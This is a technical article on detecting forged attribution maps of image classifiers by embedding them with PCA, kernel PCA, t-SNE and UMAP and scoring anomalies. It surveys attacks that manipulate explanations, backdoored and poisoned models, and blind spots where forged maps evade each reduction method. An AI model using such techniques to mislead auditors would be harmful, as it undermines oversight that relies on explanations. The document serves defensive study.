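# Detecting manipulated explanations of image classifiers by reducing attribution maps to a few dimensions

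## Attribution maps and the ways they can be manipulated

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as breeds of dog or kinds of road sign. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the adjustable numbers in this arithmetic, called weights. For each picture, the network outputs one probability per class and predicts the class with the highest probability. These probabilities don't indicate which part of the picture produced the result.

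An attribution map is an array with one relevance score per pixel or region, meant to show what the classifier's output depended on. Software usually draws it as a coloured overlay on the picture. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the general task as distributing credit or blame for a single prediction among the features of the input. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, retells a well-known case in which Lapuschkin and colleagues found a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark rather than by the animals. If the test pictures carry the same watermark, an accuracy figure cannot expose this shortcut, but a map with its highest scores on the watermark can.

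### Three families of attribution method

The simplest family of methods uses input gradients. For each pixel, these methods compute how fast the predicted class's score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. Simple Gradients takes the absolute value of this derivative, keeps the largest value among the pixel's colour channels, and usually rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The gradient describes a linear model's behaviour everywhere, but a deep network's score varies more like rough terrain with steep edges, as Noppel puts it, and the maps tend to look scattered. A derivative also measures sensitivity to change, which is not quite the same as how much a pixel contributed. Several variants respond to these problems. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one, and SmoothGrad averages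 the maps of about 50 noisy copies of the image.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional network passes the picture through successive layers of filters, and each filter, or channel, produces a small grid of activations that preserves the rough layout of the scene. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last convolutional layer, weights each one by how strongly the class score depends on it, and adds them up. In the notation of Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, slightly simplified, the map for class *c* is

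$$h_c(x) = \mathrm{upscale}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, a_k\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial a_{k,i}}$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation grid of channel $k$, $n$ is the number of cells in that grid, and $f_c$ is the network's output for the class. The weight $w_k$ is an average derivative, and "upscale" enlarges the small grid to the size of the picture by interpolation. Many implementations also set negative sums to zero before enlarging. The map depends on the class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "labrador" covers the dog and the map for "tabby cat" covers the cat. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and easy to read, which partly explains their popularity. Noppel counted 36,871 citations of the method in February 2026.

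Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and works backwards. The class score is the initial stock of relevance, and each neuron hands its share down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. The basic rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ in the later layer, $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the earlier one, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight between them. Suppose a neuron holds relevance 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons below. It passes 4 to the first and 2 to the second. The total stays constant from layer to layer, a property called conservation, until it reaches the pixels. In practice, different layers get somewhat different versions of the rule, because this improves the maps.

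These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Anyone comparing a new map with older ones should therefore compute them all with the same method and settings, because a difference between methods could easily look like tampering.

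### Explanation space

The explanation space is the set of all possible attribution maps, each treated as one point with as many coordinates as the map has scores. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's 2024 systematisation of attacks on explanation methods, defines it as the space for which the method determines relevance values, which in most settings is a subset of the input space. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel. Its map usually has one score per pixel, so the map is a point with 50,176 coordinates. Two maps are close when their scores are similar pixel by pixel. Hahnemann and colleagues measure the distance by the mean squared error.

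A Grad-CAM map is much easier to compress than its 50,176 scores suggest. A common network such as ResNet-50 shrinks a picture of this size to a 7 by 7 grid at its last convolutional layer, and enlarging the grid adds no information, so 49 numbers determine the whole map. Because interpolation is linear, all such maps lie in the same 49-dimensional subspace of the explanation space. If an attacker alters the picture but not the network, the forged map also lies in this subspace. It therefore can't be detected by checking whether it falls outside the subspace, only by an unusual position within it. Gradient and LRP maps have no comparable limit, since their scores can vary from pixel to pixel.

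### Five attack goals

An attacker can often change a classifier's prediction by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice. The same kind of alteration can change the attribution map, because the map depends on local properties of the network that may vary sharply between nearly identical pictures. Hahnemann and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker alters, preserves or ignores each of the two outputs, the prediction and the map.

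| Goal | Prediction | Attribution map | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only (the ordinary adversarial example) | Changes | The attacker ignores it; it may shift as a side effect | A wrong label, perhaps with an odd map |
| Explanation-preserving | Changes | Stays as it was | A wrong label with the map of the original picture |
| Explanation-only | The attacker ignores it; it may or may not change | Changes | A false map, with a label that may be right or wrong |
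| Prediction-preserving | Stays as it was | Changes | The original label with false reasons |
| Dual | Changes | Changes | A wrong label with a map of the attacker's design |

Whether an attack ignores the attribution map or preserves it matters for detection. In an ordinary adversarial example, any change to the map is a side effect that the attacker has not tried to hide. A method that detects these images may not detect an attack that also controls the map.

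*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) describes an attack that changes an image's attribution map while preserving the classifier's prediction. It reports tests on VGG-16, a standard network, using 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each attribution method. Each run took the map of one image as the target and altered a second image until its map resembled the target. In the illustrated example, an altered picture of a dog produces the map of a cat. By every similarity measure in the study, the forged maps were close to their targets and the altered images remained very similar to the originals.

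Explanation-preserving attacks do the opposite, changing the predicted label while keeping the attribution map close to that of the unaltered image. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) describes one such attack, ADV², which changes the label to "sandbar" in one example. It is designed to evade systems that inspect attribution maps for signs of an attack.

How far an attack moves the attribution map depends heavily on the attacker's goal. Hahnemann and colleagues attacked undefended networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images, before testing adversarial training as a defence. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Explanation-preserving and dual attacks both reduced the networks' accuracy to zero. The explanation-preserving attack moved the maps by a mean squared error of only 0.001 on average, while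 a dual attack that pushed the maps as far as possible from the originals moved them by 0.339. These results measure how well the attacks work on small images, not how well they can be detected. They do suggest that a test that uses only the map, and not the predicted label, would have almost no change to detect in the explanation-preserving case.

Hahnemann and colleagues often used a plain square as the target map for the attack to imitate, and the dual attack came close enough to count as successful in 99.3% of cases, by a threshold they derived from the judgements of seven annotators. They chose the square partly because it looks very different from the maps that common datasets normally yield. This makes attacks easier to measure, but a real attacker has little reason to choose such a conspicuous target. Noppel points out that the genuine map of another image can also serve as the target,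 which guarantees a plausible result. Detection rates for squares may therefore be a poor guide to how often a detector would catch maps copied from other images.

### Changing the image and changing the model

The attacks described so far leave the classifier alone. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write $g(f,x)$ for the explanation of model $f$ on input $x$, and express an image manipulation that preserves the prediction as

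$$x \to x' : \quad g(f,x) \neq g(f,x'), \quad f(x) \approx f(x')$$

In a model manipulation the images stay the same and the weights change:

$$f \to f' : \quad g(f,x) \neq g(f',x), \quad f(x) \approx f'(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ in the data}$$

Manipulating an image usually affects one map, though some attackers look for a single alteration that works on many images. A manipulated model can produce misleading maps for every image it is given. To pass routine testing, it must be about as accurate as the original or, more strictly, make the same predictions. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) includes examples of such models on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), where the manipulated model's maps differ from the original's for the same images.

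Some attacks combine the two. A backdoored model gives correct predictions and normal maps unless a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. It then gives the prediction and map that the attacker chose. Noppel also includes attackers who poison the training data, which changes the model indirectly, and attackers who take over the whole system. An attacker who controls the whole system can return the explanation of a different, more trustworthy model.

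A defender who wants to compare new maps with known good ones needs to consider how an attacker could manipulate them. If only the image is suspect, the defender can still collect trustworthy maps from the model. If someone altered the model before the defender collected the reference maps, those maps may already contain the manipulation. A backdoor also alters the model, but maps of clean images still show normal behaviour because the forged map appears only with the trigger. If the attacker controls the system that reports the maps, comparison is of little use unless the defender computes the maps independently.

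### What a human auditor stands to lose

Attribution maps can help people judge when to rely on a classifier. Noppel cites an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues in which 410 participants gathered mushrooms in a virtual forest and decided, with the help of an AI app, whether to eat them. Those who also received Grad-CAM maps had better-calibrated trust in the app. However, someone who has learned to look for a sensible map before accepting a prediction may accept a wrong prediction because a forged map looks right.

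Noppel argues that explanations that can be forged can leave a system more vulnerable than having no explanations, because they create a "false sense of security". Baniecki and Biecek write that manipulated explanations lead people to misread models during audits, debugging and scientific discovery. An auditor may pass a biased model whose maps look fair, and a developer may spend weeks correcting a fault that the model does not have. Noppel also reports backdoor attacks that bypassed SentiNet and Februus, two automated defences that use attribution maps to find triggers.

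This matters to regulators because compliance with European law, notably the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act, has to be checked. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), a white paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), notes that people often promote explanation methods as a way to do this. It considers the methods useful for research and for improving models, but questions whether they can be used securely and reliably in assessment procedures and digital consumer protection.

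### The proposed check

One possible safeguard is to check whether a new map resembles maps that are known to be sound. The defender first builds a benign reference set of attribution maps computed on trusted images with a trusted model. A reduction method then replaces the thousands of values in each map with a few coordinates, called its embedding. Candidate methods are principal component analysis (PCA), its nonlinear extension kernel PCA, and t-SNE and UMAP, which are best known for drawing two-dimensional pictures of data. When a new image arrives, the defender computes its map in the same way, places it among the reference maps and derives an anomaly score, which rises as the map becomes less like the benign reference set. If the score is high, the defender sends the case to a human or blocks the prediction. This works only if benign maps occupy a limited region of explanation space,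 manipulated maps fall outside it, the reduction keeps the difference visible, and an attacker who knows about the check cannot steer the map back inside. There appears to be no published test of the complete procedure on deliberately manipulated maps, so the case for it depends on evidence about its separate steps.

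## Reducing attribution maps with PCA, kernel PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

The check starts from a table of attribution scores in which each row is one map from the benign reference set and each column is one pixel position, so 2,000 maps of 224 by 224 pixels give 2,000 rows and 50,176 columns. All four reduction methods compare maps by their scores at matching positions. Two sound maps of the same dog can therefore lie far apart in explanation space if the dog stands on the left of one picture and on the right of the other. The defender can remove some of this harmless variation before the reduction, but each way of doing so also removes something an attacker might change.

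### Preparing the maps

LRP and some gradient methods give signed scores. A positive score counts as evidence for the class, and a negative score as evidence against it. The defender can keep the signs, take absolute values, or set negative scores to zero, as many Grad-CAM implementations do. Taking absolute values hides sign reversals, so an attack that turns a score of +5 on the edge of a tumour into −5 leaves the absolute map unchanged. Setting negative scores to zero hides any change from one negative score to another. Signs are less useful in plain gradient maps, where they only show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score.

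The overall size of the scores also varies between maps. In LRP, conservation makes a map's total reflect the class score, so two maps with the same shape can lie far apart because the network gave one image a higher score. Dividing each map by the sum of its absolute scores removes this difference. For example, scores of 6, 3 and 1 become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as do scores of 12, 6 and 2. An attack that doubled or halved every score would be undetectable after this step, so a careful defender would store the original total separately. Dividing by the sum of the signed scores is risky because positive and negative scores can nearly cancel, which inflates the whole map. Dividing by the highest score lets a single extreme pixel set the scale for all the others.

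Pooling replaces each block of pixels with its average. Blocks of 32 by 32 pixels turn a 224 by 224 map into a 7 by 7 grid, which cuts 50,176 scores to 49. This makes the map less sensitive to small shifts of an object and smooths the scatter typical of gradient maps. However, each cell averages 1,024 pixels, so an attacker who raises every score in a 4 by 4 patch within one block by 10 units raises the cell's average by only 0.16. Moving relevance around within a block does not change the average at all. If the scores are signed, a +1 and a −1 in the same block cancel unless the defender takes absolute values before pooling. For Grad-CAM, the defender can use the coarse grid before the software enlarges it.

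The defender must also decide whether to build one embedding for all classes or one for each class. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) analyzed each class separately. They reduced the attribution maps for a class with spectral embedding, a graph-based method, then used t-SNE or UMAP to plot the result in two dimensions. They were looking for shortcuts that a network had learned from its training data, such as watermarks, rather than for forged maps.

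With separate embeddings for each class, the predicted label determines which reference maps the proposed check uses. This gives the defender some chance of detecting an attack that barely moves the map. Suppose an explanation-preserving attack relabels a dog as a sandbar and leaves the map on the dog. In a joint embedding, the map falls among thousands of other dog maps and looks ordinary, but in an embedding built only from sandbar maps it may look out of place. This works only if maps of the two classes differ in shape, and two classes of centred objects may well produce similar maps. Separate embeddings also leave fewer reference maps for each class, and McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), who introduced UMAP, warn that its approximations can give poor results with fewer than 500 samples.

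As with the attribution method itself, the preparation must be the same for every map.

### PCA

Principal component analysis is the linear baseline. It replaces the original coordinates with a few directions along which the reference maps vary most. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the prepared reference maps, each written as a column of $D$ scores, and let $\mu$ be their average. The covariance matrix is

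$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

The eigenvectors of $C$ are at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue equals the variance of the reference maps along its eigenvector. The defender scales the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues to length 1 and uses them as the columns of a matrix $U$. A set of $N$ maps can vary in at most $N-1$ directions, so 500 maps yield at most 499 useful components even if each map has 50,176 scores.

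Placing a new map $x$ takes one subtraction and one matrix multiplication. The same matrix also gives the best approximation $\hat{x}$ of the map from the retained dimensions, and with it the reconstruction error:

$$y = U^\top(x-\mu), \qquad \hat{x} = \mu + Uy, \qquad e(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert$$

The directions that keep the most variance also minimize the total squared reconstruction error on the reference maps, as Steinberg and Munro (2021) point out in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*.

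The coordinates alone may miss a strange map. Suppose each map scores only two regions, the average map is (5, 5), and the two scores rise and fall together in benign maps. PCA with one component keeps the direction in which both scores increase equally. A new map with scores (8, 2) differs from the average by (3, −3), which is at right angles to that direction. Its coordinate is therefore 0, at the centre of the benign maps, although no benign map looks like it. The whole difference appears in the reconstruction error, which is √18, or about 4.2.

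PCA can bring two maps closer together but never move them further apart. Maps that are far apart in the embedding are therefore at least as far apart in the prepared data, but maps that are close together may still differ in the directions PCA discarded. Each component has the same layout as a map, so an analyst can display it as a picture and see which regions it combines. McInnes and colleagues recommend linear methods such as PCA over UMAP when people need to interpret the dimensions.

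PCA can only fit flat shapes. If benign maps have a single bright spot that can appear anywhere from left to right, they form a curve in explanation space. The average of a map with the spot on the left and one with the spot on the right has two faint spots, so it is not benign. PCA retains the whole flat region around the curve, so this average can still have a small reconstruction error and coordinates near the middle.

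### Kernel PCA

Kernel PCA applies the same procedure after a nonlinear transformation of the maps. The transformed space may have infinitely many dimensions, but the calculation needs only the similarity between each pair of maps, which a function called a kernel supplies. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly. The defender computes the $N \times N$ matrix $K$ of similarities between reference maps and centres it, which corresponds to subtracting the average map in PCA:

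$$\tilde{K} = K - \mathbf{1}_N K - K\mathbf{1}_N + \mathbf{1}_N K \mathbf{1}_N$$

Every entry of the matrix $\mathbf{1}_N$ is $1/N$. The next step is to find the eigenvectors $a_m$ of length 1 and the eigenvalues $\lambda_m$ that satisfy $\tilde{K}a_m = \lambda_m a_m$, and to keep those with the largest eigenvalues. The coordinate of a new map on component $m$ is

$$y_m(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_m}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{m,i}\,\tilde{k}(x_i,x)$$

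where $\tilde{k}$ is the kernel after the same centring:

$$\tilde{k}(x_i,x) = k(x_i,x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j k(x_j,x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,l}k(x_j,x_l)$$

This formula for out-of-sample projection is exact but slower than PCA's, because it compares the new map with every reference map.

The Gaussian kernel treats distant maps in a way that a detector has to allow for. If a new map is far from all the reference maps, every similarity $k(x_i,x)$ is practically zero. The terms that depend on $x$ vanish, and what remains is

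$$y_m(x) \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_m}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{m,i}\,\bar{k}_i$$

where $\bar{k}_i$ is the average similarity of reference map $i$ to the whole reference set. The new map no longer appears in the expression. All sufficiently distant maps therefore land on the same point, whichever direction they lie in and however far away they are.

That point can coincide with a benign one. For example, if three reference maps lie on a straight line, spaced $\sigma$ apart, their coordinates on the first component are about −0.66, 0 and 0.66. Maps 10$\sigma$ and 1,000$\sigma$ away both get the coordinate 0, the same as the middle reference map. A defender who looked only at this component would call both distant maps typical.

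The reconstruction error avoids the problem, provided that the defender measures it in the transformed space, where its square is

$$r(x) = \tilde{k}(x,x) - \sum_m y_m(x)^2$$

In the example, with one retained component, the error is 1.63 for a distant map and 0.16 for the middle reference map. The error stops growing once all similarities reach zero, so it separates distant maps from benign ones but doesn't indicate how distant they are. Turning the approximation back into an attribution map is harder because a point in the transformed space may not correspond to any map, so the software has to search for a close one.

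The results depend heavily on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is very small, each reference map is similar only to itself, and almost any new map counts as distant. If it is very large, the results approach those of ordinary PCA.

### t-SNE

PCA and kernel PCA compute directions. t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, instead arranges points on a plane so that maps that are neighbours in explanation space are also neighbours in the picture. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the calculation, which begins by converting distances into probabilities:

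$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{p_{i|j}+p_{j|i}}{2N}$$

The number $p_{j|i}$ is large when map $j$ is one of the closest to map $i$. Each map has its own width $\sigma_i$, which the algorithm adjusts until the probabilities spread over a chosen effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity. A common value is 30. The widths are smaller in crowded regions than in sparse ones.

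For the points $y_i$ in the picture, t-SNE uses similarities based on Student's t-distribution, which falls off more slowly than a Gaussian:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The slow decline lets moderately different maps sit well apart, which relieves crowding in two dimensions. The algorithm then moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of numbers:

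$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

A pair with a large $p_{ij}$ and a small $q_{ij}$ adds a great deal to this sum, so separating close neighbours increases it much more than placing unrelated maps near each other does.

Standard t-SNE returns coordinates only for the maps it was run on and provides no formula for placing a new map. The defender can rerun t-SNE with the new map included, but then every point may move, and a boundary drawn around the benign points in the previous plot no longer applies. Rerunning also lets an untrusted map influence where the trusted ones go. Bergam and colleagues added a single point at the mean of 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot. Their example is artificial, but one point can influence the others in any joint run.

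Alternatively, the defender can fix the reference points and move only the new one until its similarities match its neighbour probabilities as closely as possible. This leaves the existing embedding unchanged but loses information about how far the new map is from the reference set. The probabilities $p_{j|i}$ always add up to 1, even for a map that resembles nothing in the set. Suppose an attack adds to a benign map a pattern of norm $h$ that is orthogonal to all the variation in the reference set. By Pythagoras's theorem, the map's squared distance to every reference map grows by $h^2$. The factor $\exp(-h^2/2\sigma_i^2)$ then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of $p_{j|i}$ and cancels. The altered map therefore has the same neighbour probabilities as the original and is placed at the same point, however large $h$ is. PCA coordinates would also miss this pattern, but the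 PCA reconstruction error would grow with $h$, and t-SNE has no such error.

### UMAP

UMAP, or uniform manifold approximation and projection, resembles t-SNE in outline but starts from a graph that connects each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours. McInnes and colleagues define the weight of the connection from map $i$ to its neighbour $j$ as

$$w_{i\to j} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

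where $d$ is the distance between maps and $\rho_i$ is the distance from map $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The algorithm sets $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$. Because of the subtraction, the nearest neighbour always gets the full weight of 1, and every map has at least one strong connection. The weights in the two directions may differ, and UMAP combines them into

$$w_{ij} = w_{i\to j} + w_{j\to i} - w_{i\to j}\,w_{j\to i}$$

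Similarity in the embedding is a smooth function of distance. The constants $a$ and $b$ follow from a setting for how tightly points may pack together:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+a\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2b}}$$

The embedding should then minimise the cross-entropy between the two graphs,

$$\sum_{i,j}\left[w_{ij}\log\frac{w_{ij}}{q_{ij}} + (1-w_{ij})\log\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}\right]$$

The left-hand term pulls connected maps together, and the right-hand term pushes unconnected ones apart. Computing the push for all pairs would take too long, so after each pull the software pushes the map away from only a few randomly chosen maps, typically five. According to *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020), this sampling makes the repulsion much weaker than the formula implies. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) reports that even severely disturbing the connection weights left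 the main structures of an embedding visible. The embedding depends mostly on which maps are connected, and much less on how close they were.

The number of neighbours $k$ sets the scale of the structure that UMAP preserves. With small values, UMAP can turn sampling noise into apparent clusters, and with large values it averages out fine detail. UMAP can produce embeddings with ten or more dimensions, whereas t-SNE becomes very slow beyond two or three. McInnes and colleagues mention anomaly detection as a use that benefits from the extra dimensions.

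### How UMAP places a new map

The 2018 UMAP paper lists adding unseen points as future work, although it notes that experimental versions of some planned features already existed. The standard Python package, umap-learn, now lets users fit UMAP to reference data and then transform new data, as its *Transforming New Data with UMAP* explains. In *On Out-of-sample Embedding in UMAP*, Islam and Fleischer (2026) write that they knew of no published description of the method umap-learn uses to transform new data, and they provide one.

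For a new map $u$, the software finds the $k$ nearest reference maps and computes weights as before, subtracting the distance to the nearest one. It then scales the weights to sum to 1, chooses a starting position for the new point, and moves only that point. The neighbours attract it, and randomly chosen reference points repel it. The starting position depends on the program. The *umap_transform* function in the R package uwot can start the point at a weighted average of its neighbours' coordinates. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (2021) describes a variant called Progressive UMAP, which starts the point at its nearest neighbour's position plus a little random noise.

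Both choices place the new point among benign points before the optimisation begins, and the weights tend to keep it there. Suppose the three nearest reference maps lie at distances of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 from a benign new map. Subtracting the smallest distance leaves 0, 0.2 and 0.5, which produce weights of 1, 0.45 and 0.14. If a forged map has the same three neighbours at distances of 101.0, 101.2 and 101.5, the subtraction leaves the same values and produces the same weights. Apart from the random pushes, UMAP places the two maps in the same spot. The defender can still tell them apart by recording the distance to the nearest reference map before the reduction, which UMAP computes anyway.

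Experiments with ordinary data support this account. umap-learn's *Transforming New Data with Parametric UMAP* describes a demonstration in which UMAP learned an embedding from 26,995 images of handwritten digits, none of them 2s, and then placed 30,000 new images that included 2s. It placed the familiar digits correctly, but put many of the 2s on top of other digits and spread some between the clusters. UMAP can also misplace outliers that were in the data it learned from. *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) gives an example with two clusters and two outliers in a plane, where UMAP drew the outliers into the clusters although it did not need to reduce the number of dimensions. The paper suggests that outliers may be generally impossible to preserve because each point is guaranteed a strong connection to its nearest neighbour, and it proposes detecting them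 before running UMAP. Neither test involved attribution maps, but UMAP calculates the weights with the same formula whatever the data represent.

Placement errors might also make a benign map look anomalous. Islam and Fleischer found that new points often end up at the edge of a cluster when their true neighbours are in the middle. In the interior, the random pushes come from all sides and roughly balance, but near the edge most come from the same side and can drive the point outwards or even out of the cluster. Because the pushes are random, the same map can land in different places on different runs unless the defender fixes the random seed.

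The software version also needs to stay the same. According to a warning in umap-learn's *Source code for umap.umap_*, a future release will change the default methods for finding neighbours and laying out points, so a detector calibrated on one version may not work properly with the next.

### Parametric variants

A parametric variant trains a neural network $f_\theta$ to compute an attribution map's embedding directly. After training, the network embeds any new map in a single pass and always gives the same map the same coordinates.

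Parametric UMAP replaces $y_i$ with $f_\theta(x_i)$ in the cross-entropy formula and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ instead of the individual points. Islam and Fleischer, who used seven-layer networks, report that this reduces the drift towards cluster edges and gives better embeddings than ordinary UMAP, particularly for complex data such as medical images. The same substitution is possible in t-SNE, but the network is harder to train because the denominator of $q_{ij}$ sums over all pairs of points, while networks normally learn from small batches.

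It is also possible to compute an ordinary embedding first and train the network to copy it. Jung, He and colleagues (2026), in *MEDALLION*, do this by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the position that t-SNE, UMAP or another method has already assigned. This gives t-SNE the placement function that it lacks. They can also train a second network, called a decoder, to recover the original data from the embedding, which supplies a reconstruction error. In their test on small images of handwritten digits, two of the six worst-reconstructed test images were 1s that the first network had placed near the 2s and the decoder had redrawn as 2s. Their positions looked normal for a 2, and only the reconstruction error gave them away. For the proposed check this is an encouraging result, though it comes from ordinary digits that nobody had manipulated.

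Training a network only on benign maps doesn't teach it to place forged ones in an empty part of the embedding. In umap-learn's demonstration, parametric UMAP had much the same trouble as ordinary UMAP with 2s, which had been left out of the training images. Continued training on images that included 2s solved the problem, with 1% of the old images used as landmarks to keep the existing layout in place. A defender can't safely do the same, because training on incoming maps could add forged ones to what counts as normal.

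Steinberg and Munro compared several of these placement methods on 9,276 CIFAR-10 images. They altered the images to change the network's prediction and reduced the 512 activations in its second-to-last layer to two dimensions. Their score is the share of altered images whose nearest unaltered neighbour in the two-dimensional embedding belongs to the class that the network predicted. For a one-step attack, UMAP scored 86% when it built the embedding with the altered images included and 16% when it added them afterwards. Parametric UMAP fell from 86% to 82%, and PCA scored 29% both ways. t-SNE scored 86% with the altered images included but could not add new points afterwards.

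These results concern only placement, and they come from activations, not attribution maps, of ordinary adversarial examples. A high score means agreement with the prediction, not detection of the attack. The 16% figure is also hard to reconcile with umap-learn's demonstration, where familiar digits were placed correctly. Steinberg and Munro used default settings, so the drop may be larger or smaller on other data. Still, the drop is a good reason to test a UMAP-based check on maps that were not used to build the embedding, because an attractive plot of all the maps together does not test how the check handles new ones.

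A working check has to test maps one at a time, so PCA is the natural starting point. Kernel PCA is a reasonable next step if the benign maps follow curved shapes. t-SNE and UMAP are better suited to exploring the reference set, such as finding mislabelled pictures or identifying separate groups of benign maps before fitting PCA to each group. The table compares the four methods in their basic forms.

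| Method | What it preserves | Out-of-sample projection | Reconstruction | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | The directions of greatest variance | Exact formula | Exact formula for the map and its error | Number of components |
| Kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel | The directions of greatest variance after a nonlinear transformation | Exact formula, but all distant maps get nearly the same coordinates | Exact formula for the error in the transformed space; approximate search for the map | Kernel width $\sigma$, number of components |
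| t-SNE | Which maps are close neighbours | None; needs a new run, a separate fit of the new point or a trained network | None without a separate decoder | Perplexity, starting layout, random seed |
| UMAP | The graph of nearest neighbours | Iterative fit of the new point, starting near its closest reference maps | None without a separate decoder | Number of neighbours, minimum distance, number of dimensions, random seed |

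## Testing whether a new explanation resembles benign ones

A defender usually has examples of benign maps only, because the next attacker may use a new method. Learning from a single class is called one-class classification, a form of anomaly detection. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, contrasts anomaly detection with signature detection, which looks for signs of known attacks. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks, but an attacker may be able to train the system to treat an attack as normal.

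### Four anomaly scores

Let $z$ be the new map in whatever form the defender scores, either the prepared map or its embedding, and let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be the reference maps in the same form. Perhaps the simplest anomaly score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest reference map, $z_{(k)}$:

$$s_{\mathrm{NN}}(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert$$

This score assumes nothing about the shape of the benign region, so it can handle a region that is curved or split into separate groups. A larger $k$ makes the score harder to spoil with bad reference maps. With $k=1$, one forged map in the reference set makes every map close to it look normal, while with $k=50$ it takes 50 of them.

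The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the map lies from the benign average $\mu$, relative to the benign spread in that direction. In its squared form, with $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the reference maps, it is

$$s_{\mathrm{M}}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Suppose benign maps have a variance of 9 along one principal component and 1 along another. A map 3 units from the average scores 1 if it lies along the first component and 9 if it lies along the second. The formula needs the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which does not exist for 2,000 maps of 50,176 values each, because 2,000 maps cannot vary in 50,176 independent directions. Reducing the maps with PCA first solves this problem. The score is then the sum of the squared coordinates, each divided by its variance. It works best if the benign maps form a single oval cloud.

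Kernel density estimation places a small Gaussian bump on every reference map and adds up the bumps at the new map's position. The result is high where benign maps are common, so the anomaly score is its negative:

$$s_{\mathrm{KD}}(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The formula omits a constant factor that is the same for every map.

The last score is the kernel PCA reconstruction error, $r(z)$ from the previous section. *Kernel PCA for novelty detection* (2007), the companion site to the *Pattern Recognition* article of that name, provides code that uses this error to draw a boundary around a set of points. The score is closely related to kernel density. *Spherical potential* (Hoffmann, 2005) starts from the squared distance between a point and the average of the data in the transformed space. For a Gaussian kernel, this distance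 is a constant minus twice the average similarity to the data, so it ranks points as kernel density does. *Cylindrical potential* (Hoffmann, 2005) then subtracts the squared coordinates on the retained components, which gives the reconstruction error. The score is therefore equivalent to kernel density when no components are retained, and retaining some makes the test less likely to flag maps that are rare but differ from the average in the same ways as benign maps do.

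The defender can compute the first three scores in the embedding or on the prepared maps. Scores computed in a PCA embedding don't measure whatever PCA discarded, so the defender also needs the reconstruction error.

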